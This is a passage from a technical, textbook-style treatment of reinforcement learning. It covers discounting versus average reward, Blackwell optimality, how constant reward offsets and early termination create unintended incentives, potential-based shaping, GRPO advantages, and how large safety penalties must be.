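Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues described this trade-off in 2015 for agents that plan in an estimated model, and compared it to overfitting in statistics. At γ = 0, the best policy maximises the next reward, so errors in the estimated transition probabilities can't affect it. As γ rises, more policies can be best in some estimated model, and a wrong estimate is more likely to lead to a bad policy. With little data, the best γ for planning can therefore be lower than the true γ, and it rises as data accumulate.

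A lower γ has a similar effect on agents without a model. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote the TD error of an agent that trains with γ although the true discount factor is a higher number, γₑ:

r + γV(s′) − V(s) = (γ/γₑ) [(γₑ/γ) r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ − γ)/γ) V(s)]

So the agent is in effect using the true γₑ, with slightly larger rewards, a slightly smaller learning rate and a final term that pulls its estimates towards zero. This term has the same effect as adding λV(s)² to the error the agent minimises, where λ = (γₑ − γ)/(2γ). For γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, λ is 0.05. Statisticians call this regularisation and use it to stop a model from fitting noise. If the agent stores its values in a table, the pull is weaker for states it rarely visits and absent for states it never visits.

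Amit and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random MDPs, each a 4-by-4 grid. With little data, a lower γ clearly reduced the error in the value estimates, and an ordinary penalty on the squared weights helped about as much. Both helped more when the data covered the states evenly, and when the agent's starting position affected its later position for a long time. They then trained TD3, a successor to DDPG, for at most 200,000 steps to control simulated bodies, and measured the undiscounted return. A γ around 0.99 worked best at 200,000 steps. Lower values generally did better with fewer steps, but the tasks differed so much that Amit and colleagues recommend trying several values for each. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, had already used a γ that rose as it learned.

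Zurek and Chen have since derived a rule for raising γ with the amount of data when the true aim is a high average reward per step. The effective horizon should grow in proportion to the square root of n, the number of samples per state-action pair. The rule also requires a limit H on how much the starting state can matter. With two states, three actions, H = 1 and a 5 percent chance of failure, it gives a γ of 0.917 for n = 1,000 and 0.992 for n = 100,000. The rule's guarantee is far too loose to be useful at these sample sizes.

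### Average reward, and how γ can cancel out

The average reward g of a policy is its expected reward per step in the long run. The robot that recharges at low charge collects 10 cans in six steps on average, with five of those steps at high charge, so g = 5/3. For the robot that waits at low charge instead, g = 1.

A short argument connects g with discounted values. Let d(s) be the fraction of steps that a policy spends in state s in the long run. Suppose somebody picks the starting state at random, with these fractions as probabilities. The next state then has the same probabilities, and so does every later one, so the expected reward is g at each step. The expected discounted return is g + γg + γ²g + …, and therefore

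Σ d(s) V(s) = g / (1−γ).

The robot's two policies confirm this.

| γ | Action at low charge | V(high) | V(low) | Share of steps at high charge | Average of V over those steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | recharge | 16.95 | 15.25 | 5/6 | 16.67 |
| 0.9 | wait | 13.57 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | recharge | 3.64 | 1.82 | 5/6 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | wait | 3.67 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The last column is g multiplied by 10 in the upper rows and by 2 in the lower ones. Changing γ rescales the column but doesn't change the order of the policies, so recharging ranks first by this measure at every γ. Yet at γ = 0.5, waiting has the higher value in both states. Recharging still has the higher average because it keeps the robot mostly in the high-battery state, which is worth more under either policy. Q-learning compares actions within each state and doesn't weight states by how often the robot visits them, so at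 γ = 0.5 it learns to wait.

### The dispute over continuing tasks

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, use this identity to argue against discounting in tasks that never end. They start from the definition of an optimal policy as one with the highest value in every state. With a table, such a policy always exists. But a network can represent only some policies, and often none of these is best in every state. Suppose the robot spends long periods in each of two offices and its network can't tell them apart. It must either search in both or wait in both. If searching is better in one and waiting is better in the other, each policy has the higher value in one office, and the definition doesn't rank them.

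To choose between these policies, the designer has to decide how much each state counts and combine the states' values into one number. Naik and colleagues think a long-lived agent should weight the states by how often it visits them. That number then equals the average reward divided by 1−γ, so the discount factor γ doesn't affect which policy is best. The same holds for any other way of weighting rewards by delay, provided the weights have a finite sum. They conclude that γ can be a setting of the learning algorithm but shouldn't be part of the goal, and they recommend maximising average reward directly. They see no such problem in episodic tasks, where the sum of rewards already ranks all policies.

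The title of their paper goes further than this argument. Discounted return from a fixed starting state is also a single number that ranks every policy a network can represent, and policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE can maximise it. Naik and colleagues reject this objective because it gives undue importance to the start of the agent's life, which may never recur. Their objection is a judgement about what the designer wants, and it is stronger for a warehouse robot that runs for decades than for one whose owner will replace it next year.

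In some tasks, the discount also represents a real feature of the problem. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, mention money that earns interest and machines that somebody may switch off at any time, regardless of what the machines do. Maximising the average reward in such cases would solve the wrong problem. Dewanto and Gallagher object to discounting when nothing in the task corresponds to γ.

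Average reward has a serious weakness of its own, since it ignores everything that happens in a finite time. In the stairwell example, the robot breaks for good when it falls and earns nothing afterwards. If it earns 5/3 per step until then, and has any chance p of falling at each step, its average reward is 0, whether p is one in a million or one in two. At γ = 0.99, the discounted values in these two cases are about 167 and 3. A designer would surely prefer the robot expected to last a million steps, but both robots have the same average reward.

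The same example shows why average reward can be hard to optimise. It jumps from 0 to 5/3 when p reaches zero, so a learner that improves its policy in small steps gets no sign that it is getting closer. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, count such jumps among the technical complications of average reward. Another is that its Bellman update is not a contraction. Discounted planners work in every finite MDP, while most recent algorithms for average reward assume something about how the states are connected. One common assumption probably can't be checked efficiently, even when the whole MDP is known.

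### Raising γ until it stops mattering

In a finite MDP, a designer could in principle avoid choosing between the two objectives by raising γ far enough to get a Blackwell-optimal policy, which is optimal for every γ between some threshold and 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has such a policy.

Grand-Clément and Petrik outline a proof. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equations are linear, and solving them gives each state's value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values in a state is also such a ratio, so it is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many points. A finite MDP has finitely many states and deterministic policies, so the policies' ranking in any state can change at only finitely many values of γ. Between the highest of these values and 1, the rankings stay the same, so a policy that is optimal at one γ in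 this range is optimal at all of them.

The robot's best policy changes only once, at the threshold of 5/9 found earlier, so "search when high, recharge when low" is Blackwell optimal.

It also has the highest average reward, as every Blackwell-optimal policy does. Dewanto and Gallagher explain this with an expansion that goes back to Blackwell,

V(s) = g/(1−γ) + h(s) + an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1.

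The term h(s), called the bias, measures how much the agent gains or loses by starting in s, compared with earning g from the first step. For the robot at low charge it is −1.39. At γ = 0.99 the first two terms give 166.67 − 1.39 = 165.28, which agrees with the exact value to two decimals. As γ approaches 1, the first term outgrows the rest, so any difference in average reward eventually determines which policy is better. If two policies have the same average reward, the one with the higher bias is better. For example, a robot that starts in a storeroom it will never return to can leave with 100 cans or with none. Its average reward is the same either way, but only taking the cans is Blackwell optimal.

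But the threshold depends on the transition probabilities, which the designer of an agent in an unknown MDP doesn't know. It can also be extremely close to 1. *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that works like a combination lock. The robot can stand still for a reward of 0 or try the lock for a reward of −3 per attempt. It guesses each digit correctly with probability 1/10, and a wrong digit sends it back to the start. Once the lock opens, it gets a reward of 1 per step forever. If the lock has four digits, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, so the robot loses 30,000 in reward on average before it gets in. Trying is worthwhile only if the effective horizon is about 30,000 steps or more, which requires γ to be at least about 0.99997. With nine digits, the horizon has to be about 3 billion steps,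 although the whole MDP has only ten states.

Because of examples like this, any bound on the threshold that holds for all MDPs of a given size must allow the horizon to grow exponentially with the number of states. No such bound exists unless the numbers in the MDP are restricted, for example to integer rewards and probabilities that are fractions with a known denominator. Under that restriction, the discount factors at which two policies swap rank are roots of polynomials with integer coefficients, and such roots can't be arbitrarily close to 1 without equaling 1.

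Grand-Clément and Petrik used this fact to derive an upper bound on the threshold for every finite MDP of this kind. Allamigeon and colleagues tightened the bound by showing that it is enough to compare policies that differ in a single state, which gives simpler polynomials. For an MDP with n states, these polynomials have degree at most n − 1, and the lock shows that this limit can't be lowered. For deterministic MDPs, there is still a gap between the best upper and lower bounds. A planner that knows the MDP can use these results to choose a γ that is certain to be high enough, but that γ is usually much too high for learning.

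Learning becomes harder near γ = 1, even in a simple MDP. As the values grow, the differences between actions become smaller relative to the values. The robot's choice at low charge is an example.

| γ | Value of recharging | Advantage over waiting | Advantage as a share of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15.25 | 0.53 | 3.4% |
| 0.99 | 165.28 | 0.65 | 0.4% |
| 0.999 | 1,665.28 | 0.67 | 0.04% |

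At γ = 0.9, a network that estimates values to within 1 percent is accurate enough to show that recharging is better, but at γ = 0.99 its errors may hide the difference. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason to stop discounting in continuing tasks instead of raising γ towards 1.

### Learning without a discount

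An average-reward agent avoids growing values by subtracting g from every reward. A version of Q-learning for average reward uses the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r − g + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where g is an estimate that the agent adjusts as it learns. The Q-values now measure how much better or worse an action is than earning the average all along. Only the differences between them matter, so we can set the value of the robot's low-battery state to 0. The high-battery state is then worth 5/3. At low charge, recharging is worth 0 − 5/3 + 5/3 = 0, waiting is worth 1 − 5/3 = −0.67, and searching is worth −5/3 + 0.4 × 5/3 = −1. The advantage of recharging over waiting is the 0.67 that the discounted agent approached at γ = 0.999, but it is no longer hidden behind values in the thousands.

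The number of samples no longer depends on γ either. Zurek and Chen show that an agent with a simulator can estimate the transition probabilities, plan for average reward without discounting, and come within ε of the best average with a number of samples proportional to SAD/ε² × log(SA/δ). Here D is the diameter, the expected number of steps the fastest route takes between the two states that are hardest to get between. For the robot, D is 5, since getting from high to low charge takes five searches on average. In an office with a stairwell that the robot can't leave, D is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

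Average-reward methods also exist for deep networks. In 2021 Zhang and Ross adapted TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, to average reward and compared it with the original in MuJoCo, the simulator that Amit and colleagues had used. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average-reward version did better, especially on tasks with long horizons, and that later work found the same for a version of PPO. One reason may be that researchers usually score such comparisons by total or average reward, which only the average-reward agent is trained to maximize.

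Discounting may also be difficult to use because the designer has to choose γ. Adamczyk and colleagues trained SAC, a discounted actor–critic method, to control Swimmer, a simulated chain of links that has to move forward through a fluid. Discounted methods are known for failing at this task with the usual γ of 0.99. SAC solved it after careful tuning of γ, but small changes in γ still made a large difference. Adamczyk and colleagues compared their own average-reward version of SAC only with other average-reward methods, so their results don't show whether it would beat a discounted agent with a well-chosen γ.

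## When does a negative reward act as a punishment?

A designer who wants a robot to avoid something usually attaches a negative reward to it, but this doesn't always make the robot avoid it. Psychologists had faced a similar problem earlier, and they came to define punishment by its effect, as a consequence that makes the behaviour before it less likely.

### Punishment in psychology, and Turing's proposal

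The psychologist Edward Thorndike stated his law of effect in 1911, after studying how animals solve problems. If a response brings satisfaction, the animal becomes more likely to repeat it in the same situation, and if it brings discomfort, less likely. Thorndike defined discomfort by the animal's behaviour, as a state of affairs that it avoids and abandons. Postman (1947) points out in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect* that this definition risks being circular. If we can recognise discomfort only by the animal's avoidance, the law can't predict that avoidance.

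Thorndike later gave up the half of his law that dealt with punishment. In most of his punishment experiments, people chose among several responses and the experimenter said "Wrong" after an error, sometimes with a small fine or an electric shock as well. Thorndike compared how often people repeated a punished response with how often they would have picked it by guessing. He concluded that making a response strengthened it more than the punishment weakened it. If punishment helped at all, it did so by making people vary their behaviour until they found the right response.

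Thorndike's critics objected that he compared each of the five possible responses with an expected frequency of 20 percent, even though people favour some responses without feedback. Some experimenters measured these natural frequencies and found that "Wrong" weakened responses about as much as reward strengthened them. Thorndike's group also allowed for these preferences but still found no such effect. Postman also doubts that "Wrong" was much of a punishment, since it may only have prompted people to try another guess.

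Psychologists also distinguish punishment from negative reinforcement, in which a behaviour becomes more likely because it ends or prevents something unpleasant. A speeding fine is a punishment if it makes a driver slow down. A warning chime that stops when the driver fastens the seat belt is negative reinforcement for fastening it.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed teaching machines by reward and punishment. He wanted to program something like a child's mind and then educate it, rather than program an adult mind. The machine would be unlikely to repeat whatever it did shortly before a punishment signal, and more likely to repeat what led to a reward signal. Turing noted that these definitions don't assume any feelings in the machine. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox to call the experiment a success.

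Turing thought that punishments and rewards could be only part of the teaching, because a teacher who communicates only through them can convey no more information than the number of signals given. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. He therefore wanted a separate, "unemotional" channel for giving the machine orders in a symbolic language, which would greatly reduce the number of punishments needed.

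In Turing's machine, a punishment signal discourages behaviour by construction. A reward of −1 in a Markov decision process has no such built-in effect.

### Adding the same amount to every reward

Suppose the designer of the can-collecting robot subtracts 3 from every reward. Searching now gives −1, or −6 if it ends in a rescue, while waiting gives −2 and recharging −3. Every reward is negative, but the robot's best policy is the same as before.

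To see why, add a constant c to every reward in a continuing task. The return becomes

(Rₜ₊₁ + c) + γ(Rₜ₊₂ + c) + γ²(Rₜ₊₃ + c) + … = Gₜ + c/(1−γ).

The extra term is the same for every state, action and policy. With c = −3 and γ = 0.9 it is −30, so at low charge recharging is worth −14.75 instead of 15.25, while waiting is worth −15.27 and searching −15.66. The differences between the actions haven't changed. The reward of −3 for recharging doesn't discourage it, because the alternatives have become worse by the same amount.

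In an episodic task, the agent receives the constant only until the episode ends. If that takes T steps, the return changes by

c + γc + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1−γ),

or by cT without discounting. This still makes no difference if all episodes have the same length. But if the agent's behaviour affects the length, a positive c favours long episodes and a negative c favours short ones.

An agent in an undiscounted maze gets a reward of −1 per step. The goal is 10 steps away. A pit one step away ends the episode and gives an additional reward of −5. Walking to the goal has a return of −10 and jumping into the pit has a return of −6, so the best policy is to jump into the pit. The table shows the effect of adding a constant to the reward for each step.

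| Added per step | Pit | Goal | Wandering for ever | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | −10 | −∞ | pit |
| 0.5 | −5.5 | −5 | −∞ | goal |
| 1 | −5 | 0 | 0 | goal, tied with wandering |
| 2 | −4 | 10 | +∞ | wandering |

The goal becomes better than the pit once the designer adds more than 4/9 to the reward for each step. If the designer adds 1, each step earns 0, so walking to the goal and never arriving are both optimal. If the designer adds 2, each step earns 1 and the agent should never finish.

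In the original maze, the pit has the largest negative reward, but the agent goes straight to it. A psychologist could call this negative reinforcement, because falling in ends the −1 rewards. Discounting doesn't necessarily help. At γ = 0.9, the return is −6.51 for going to the goal and still −6 for falling into the pit, so the pit remains the better choice.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step of an episode changes how ending the episode compares with continuing, because the rewards after it ends are still zero.

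### Early termination and survival bonuses

Programmers who train simulated bodies to walk usually end an episode when the body falls over. This speeds up learning, since the agent doesn't spend time lying on the ground, but it can also give the agent a reason to fall.

Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, showed this with a pendulum that a motor must keep upright. The policy had one parameter, θ, and the torque was θ times the pendulum's angle from the vertical. At each step the agent received a negative reward for the angle and the torque. The best value of θ was about −0.1, which pushes a leaning pendulum back up. There was also a false optimum near 0, where the motor does almost nothing and the pendulum hangs down.

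Ending the episode when the angle exceeded 2 radians created another false optimum, at θ = 0.5. There the motor pushes the pendulum in the direction it is already leaning, which ends the episode and stops the negative rewards. This was only a local optimum, but a learner that starts nearby can get stuck in it. It disappeared when Hämäläinen and colleagues added a bonus for every step before termination, or when they made all the rewards non-negative. They recommend combining termination with non-negative rewards, though in other tests on the pendulum such rewards slowed optimisation.

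The size of the bonus matters too. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, trained a simulated two-legged walker with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step, then tested it without the bonus. A bonus of 1 gave by far the best results. With too small a bonus the walker learned to fall forward, and with too large a bonus it learned to balance without taking a step.

A large bonus can do this even if walking is still the best policy. For example, suppose walking earns 1 per step and standing earns nothing, apart from the bonus. A beginner falls in 0.5 percent of its walking steps and a skilled walker in 0.1 percent, and γ = 0.99.

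| Bonus per step | Walking, beginner | Walking, skilled | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.9 | 91.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 133.8 | 182.0 | 100 |
| 5 | 401.3 | 546.0 | 500 |

With a bonus of 5, standing still is better than walking badly but worse than walking well. A beginner therefore does best for now by standing still, so it never gets the practice it needs.

An episode can also end for a reason unrelated to the agent's behaviour. Many simulators stop after 1,000 steps, and a learning program that treats this as a real ending gives the future a value of 0. If rewards are mostly positive, this acts as a punishment for whatever the agent was doing at the time. Reda and colleagues found that performance improved significantly when the program used its estimate of the next state's value instead of 0, particularly for two simulated animals that often reached the limit.

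### Penalties that shrink during a violation

A related problem affects agents that have both penalties and safety limits. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to work under lunar gravity. In their method, Constraints as Terminations, breaking a limit raises the chance δ that the agent loses its current reward and all later ones. For soft limits, such as a maximum joint speed, δ was at most 25 percent by the end of training. For hard limits, such as the one against tipping over, it was 100 percent.

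In practice, the method multiplies rewards by 1 − δ. Suppose a step earns 5 for the task and −3 for using a lot of power. If the robot also breaks a soft limit and δ is 0.25, the power penalty shrinks to −2.25. If it breaks a hard limit, the penalty drops to zero, so using more power no longer lowers the reward. High power use and broken limits tend to coincide, because the fast, forceful movements that use the most power also break the limits on speed and torque.

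A violation by itself benefits the agent only when the current reward and the discounted future together are negative, because the factor 1 − δ applies to both. This qualifies Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues' conclusion that penalties give the agent an incentive to break its limits. With δ = 0.25, a violation lowers a total of 8 to 6 but raises a total of −8 to −6. In either case, the power penalty is weaker during a violation.

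The proposed remedy is to make every reward non-negative. The robot gets a reward that is highest at zero power and falls towards 0 as power rises, instead of a penalty that grows with power use. A violation can then only reduce the return. This argument follows from the formula, so it applies to any method that scales rewards in this way, but a designer can't tell from the formula alone how much the change will affect a trained robot.

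### Extra rewards that leave the best policy alone

Designers often want to add rewards that guide the agent, such as a bonus for moving closer to the goal. In the maze, a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal raises the reward for that step from −1 to 2, while a step back still gives −1. The agent can then gain 1 each time it steps forward and back, without ever reaching the goal.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of extra reward that avoids this, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

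F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Whatever the agent gains by moving to a higher potential, it loses again by moving back. Over an episode of T steps, the potentials of all the states in between cancel, and the extra rewards add up to

γᵀΦ(S_T) − Φ(S₀).

In an episodic task, every terminal state must have a potential of 0. Then only −Φ(S₀) is left, which doesn't depend on what the agent does, so the best policy stays the same. In a continuing task with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the first term tends to 0 without this condition. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other kind of extra reward for transitions is guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every MDP, which matters to a designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities.

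For the maze, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal, which is −10 at the start. The goal and the pit are terminal states with potential 0. The return is now −10 + 10 = 0 for walking to the goal and −6 + 10 = 4 for the pit, so the pit is still better by 4. Shaping can help an agent learn the best policy sooner, but if the reward makes the wrong policy best, that policy remains best after shaping.

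If the designer forgets the condition and gives the pit a potential of −11, because it lies 11 steps from the goal, the pit's return is −7 and the agent walks to the goal. The mistake helps here because it amounts to an extra penalty of 11 for the pit, but in another maze it could just as easily make a bad ending attractive.

Adding a constant c to every reward is a case of shaping, with a potential of −c/(1−γ) in every state, so it doesn't change which policy is best in a continuing task. In an episodic task, it breaks the condition that terminal states have zero potential. The designer can fix this by adding c/(1−γ) instead of c on the last step. With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the last step gets an extra 10, which equals the discounted total of an extra 1 on that step and every later step if the task had continued forever.

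### What the learner compares a reward with

Most learning rules depend on how a result compares with some expectation. In an actor–critic method, the sign of the TD error determines whether the action becomes more or less likely. If the critic's estimate was −5 and the episode ends with a reward of −3, the error is +2 and the agent becomes more likely to repeat the action.

A positive reward can also act as a punishment. When the can collector picked at random among its three actions at low charge, waiting had a reward of 1 and an advantage of −0.33. An update proportional to that advantage makes waiting less likely, so the reward of 1 acts as a punishment.

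Early in learning, the agent's expectation is the initial value the designer chose. If all Q-values start at 0 and all rewards are negative, every action turns out worse than expected the first time the agent tries it, so untried actions look better. The robot that started at 0 got stuck waiting at low charge under the original rewards. When 3 is subtracted from every reward, its first wait lowers its estimate for waiting to −0.2. It then tries the other two actions, whose estimates are still 0, so its first three decisions at low charge are all different.

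The subtraction has the same effect as keeping the original rewards and starting every Q-value at 30, which is even more optimistic than the 20 in the earlier example. The effect is less reliable with a neural network, because updating the estimate for one action can also lower the estimates for actions the agent hasn't tried.

### Right and wrong answers in a group

GRPO, a method for training language models, uses the average score of a group of answers as the baseline it subtracts from each score. Its original version also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers typically score a right answer 1 and a wrong one either 0 or −1. If two of eight answers are right, the two scoring schemes give the following results.

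| Score for a wrong answer | Average | Standard deviation | Advantage, right | Advantage, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0.866 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

The advantages are the same because subtracting the average cancels any constant added to all the scores, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any change of scale. A score of −100 for wrong answers would again give +1.73 and −0.58. If the method doesn't divide by the standard deviation, a score of −1 doubles the advantages but doesn't change their signs.

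When all eight answers in a group are wrong, each has an advantage of 0, so even a score of −1 has no effect. This happens in 43 percent of groups for a question that the model answers correctly 10 percent of the time.

Large penalties start to matter when there are more than two possible scores, though not always as the designer intended. Suppose one of the six wrong answers is dangerous and scores −10, while the other five score 0. The average falls to −1. The right answers now have an advantage of +0.58, the dangerous one −2.63, and the harmless wrong ones +0.29, so training makes the harmless wrong answers more likely. With a penalty of −100, the dangerous answer's advantage only falls to −2.65, while the right and harmless wrong answers are nearly equal at +0.40 and +0.37.

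### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested punishment without reward in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. Psychologists would call their "negative reinforcement" punishment, because it makes wrong answers less likely. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with eight sampled answers per problem. One version learned only from right answers, each scored +1, and another only from wrong answers, each scored −1. They had to switch off the usual normalisation for both, because it would have turned a batch of identical scores into zeros.

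They measured the percentage of test problems the model solved within a given number of attempts. The next table includes AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
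| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, right answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, the model that learned only from wrong answers scored within a point of the models trained with PPO and GRPO on the first attempt. With 256 attempts, it solved as many problems as the untrained model, while the model that learned only from right answers solved fewer. The AIME results with 256 attempts are weaker evidence, because the gap between 46.7 and 53.3 percent is two problems.

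Zhu and colleagues found a similar result with a second model, Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without a long stretch of reasoning first. They trained it in its non-reasoning mode. Training on wrong answers alone raised its first-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0 percent, close to the 94.5 percent it reached in its reasoning mode before this training. Training on right answers alone brought no improvement.

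The probabilities of a right and a wrong answer add up to 1, so making right answers more likely by some amount makes wrong answers less likely by the same amount. The two versions therefore have the same average gradient in the plain objective and differ only by a baseline. Their different results must come from training on a limited number of samples, or from details such as making several updates with each batch.

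Zhu and colleagues explain the difference by how training on one sampled answer affects the alternatives. Suppose three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model samples the first. If the answer turns out to be wrong, the update lowers the first token's score in proportion to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and raises the other two in proportion to 0.18 and 0.06, so the more probable alternative gains more. If the answer is right, the signs reverse, and the update lowers the alternatives' scores even if they would also have led to a right answer. Over many samples, this concentrates the model on the solutions it happened to find first. The model trained on right answers did quickly lose variety in its output, while the one trained on wrong answers kept nearly all of it.

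Wrong answers also contain many ordinary words and correct grammar, which training should not change. The update for a token with a probability of 0.99 is proportional to only 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, so the model mostly keeps its high-probability tokens.

Plyusov and colleagues calculated how often a group contains both right and wrong answers but misses a rare correct method. If half of a model's answers are right, and a tenth of those use the rare method, this happens in 45 percent of groups of two, 66 percent of groups of eight and 19 percent of groups of 32. The model often learns only from the common method in medium-sized groups, because groups of two often give no signal at all and groups of 32 usually include the rare method. To counter this, they gave less weight to questions the model already answers mostly correctly. For a Qwen2.5 7B model trained with GRPO in groups of eight,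 this raised the average share of mathematics problems solved within 256 attempts from 64.1 to 70.3 percent. Their method reduces the weight of right and wrong answers alike, so the result supports the explanation about limited samples more than the case for punishment as such.

Training on wrong answers alone also has limits. It can only shift probability towards answers the model was already reasonably likely to give, so it should help less when none of those answers are good. Zhu and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen models, which already reason well, and used only right-or-wrong scores. After hundreds of updates, performance declined noticeably when right answers earned no reward, but not when they were given a tenth of the usual weight.

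## How large must a penalty be to make the best policy safe?

At γ = 0.9, the can-collecting robot's reward of −3 for a rescue makes recharging the best action at low charge, though a much smaller penalty would have been enough. A robot that always recharges at low charge never needs a rescue.

Call the penalty c. A search at low charge brings 2 cans with probability 0.6 and costs c with probability 0.4. Even a successful search has a drawback, because it leaves the robot at low charge when recharging would have taken it to high. Under the policy "search when high, recharge when low", the high state is worth 1.695 more than the low one, or 1.525 after one step of discounting. Searching at low charge is therefore better than recharging if

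0.6 × 2 − 0.4c > 0.6 × 1.525,

which means c below about 0.71. With a penalty of 0.70, the best policy is to search at low charge every time, and the robot needs a rescue every 7.5 steps on average. With a penalty of 0.72, it needs none.

The same comparison for any γ above 5/9 (below that, waiting beats recharging), and any probability q that the battery dies during a low-charge search, gives a threshold of

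c = 2 × (1 − q)/q × (1 − 0.8γ)/(1 + 0.2γ).

| Chance of a rescue per low-charge search | Threshold, γ = 0.6 | Threshold, γ = 0.9 | Threshold, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.39 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 8.36 | 4.27 | 3.13 |
| 0.01 | 91.9 | 47.0 | 34.4 |

The threshold falls as γ rises because a higher γ gives more weight to being at high charge in the next step, which recharging guarantees. In the top row, the threshold approaches 0.5 as γ approaches 1. We can check this limit without discounting. Per step, a robot that always searches collects 1.733 cans and needs 0.133 rescues, while one that recharges collects 1.667 cans and needs none, so always searching gains an extra half a can per rescue.

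The threshold also rises as the accident becomes rarer. If the battery died in only a tenth of low-charge searches, the original penalty of 3 would be too small at every γ below 1.

### Disasters that come some steps later

The robot gets its penalty in the same step as the mistake. A car going too fast to stop for a pedestrian has already made its mistake but hasn't hit anyone yet. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls such a state irrecoverable, because every sequence of actions from it leads to a disaster, and assumes that the disaster comes within H steps. The designer has to specify which states are disasters, but not which ones are irrecoverable.

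In their model the world is deterministic, and ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max. After a disaster, the agent stays where it is for ever and receives −C at every step. An unsafe action can at best bring r_max for H steps before the penalties start, which is worth

[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ).

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe for ever, which is worth at least r_min/(1−γ). The penalty is large enough if even the best unsafe case is worth less than the worst safe case. Multiplying both sides by 1−γ and solving for C gives

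C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, this requires the following penalties.

| Longest delay H | C, at every step after the disaster | The same penalty as one payment, C/(1−γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 200 | 6.46 | 646 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,120 |

The last column matters because programmers often end the episode at a disaster and apply the penalty only once. If they use the 0.11 from the first row this way, the penalty will be about 100 times too small.

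The formula also matches the effect of adding a constant to rewards in a continuing task. If every ordinary reward rises by 1, the required C falls by 1. For H = 10, the required C becomes −0.89, so avoiding the disaster would still be best even if the agent received almost 0.89 per step after it.

The bound is often larger than necessary because it assumes the highest possible rewards before a disaster and the lowest possible ones after a safe action. Choosing H is harder. Thomas and colleagues tested their method on simulated bodies that must not fall over or, in one task, touch the ground with their heads. They used γ = 0.99 and H = 10, which worked slightly better than H = 5, and computed C from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. A larger H covers slower disasters, but the agent must also predict that many steps with a learned model, and the model's errors accumulate. Their agent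 could not predict nearly far enough ahead to foresee the loose pipe flooding a floor after 200 steps.

### Penalties when chance plays a part

When outcomes are random, a reckless action may raise the probability of a disaster only slightly, so the penalty has to be larger. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) looked for a large enough penalty for such settings, in undiscounted tasks where reaching an unsafe state ends the episode. They call a policy safe if it minimizes the probability of an unsafe ending from every state, even if that minimum is high.

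Their penalty depends on two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the expected number of steps to the end of an episode under the slowest policy, from the state where it takes longest. (The diameter in Zurek and Chen's bound uses the fastest route.) The controllability, called K here, measures how much the agent's choices affect the chance of a safe ending. Each pair of policies has a state where their chances of a safe ending differ most, and K is the smallest of these differences across all pairs, excluding pairs that differ only in actions that have no effect. K is 1 in a deterministic world and approaches 0 as the ending comes to depend entirely on chance.

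If ordinary rewards lie between R_min and R_max, the "Minmax penalty" is

(R_max − R_min) × D / K,

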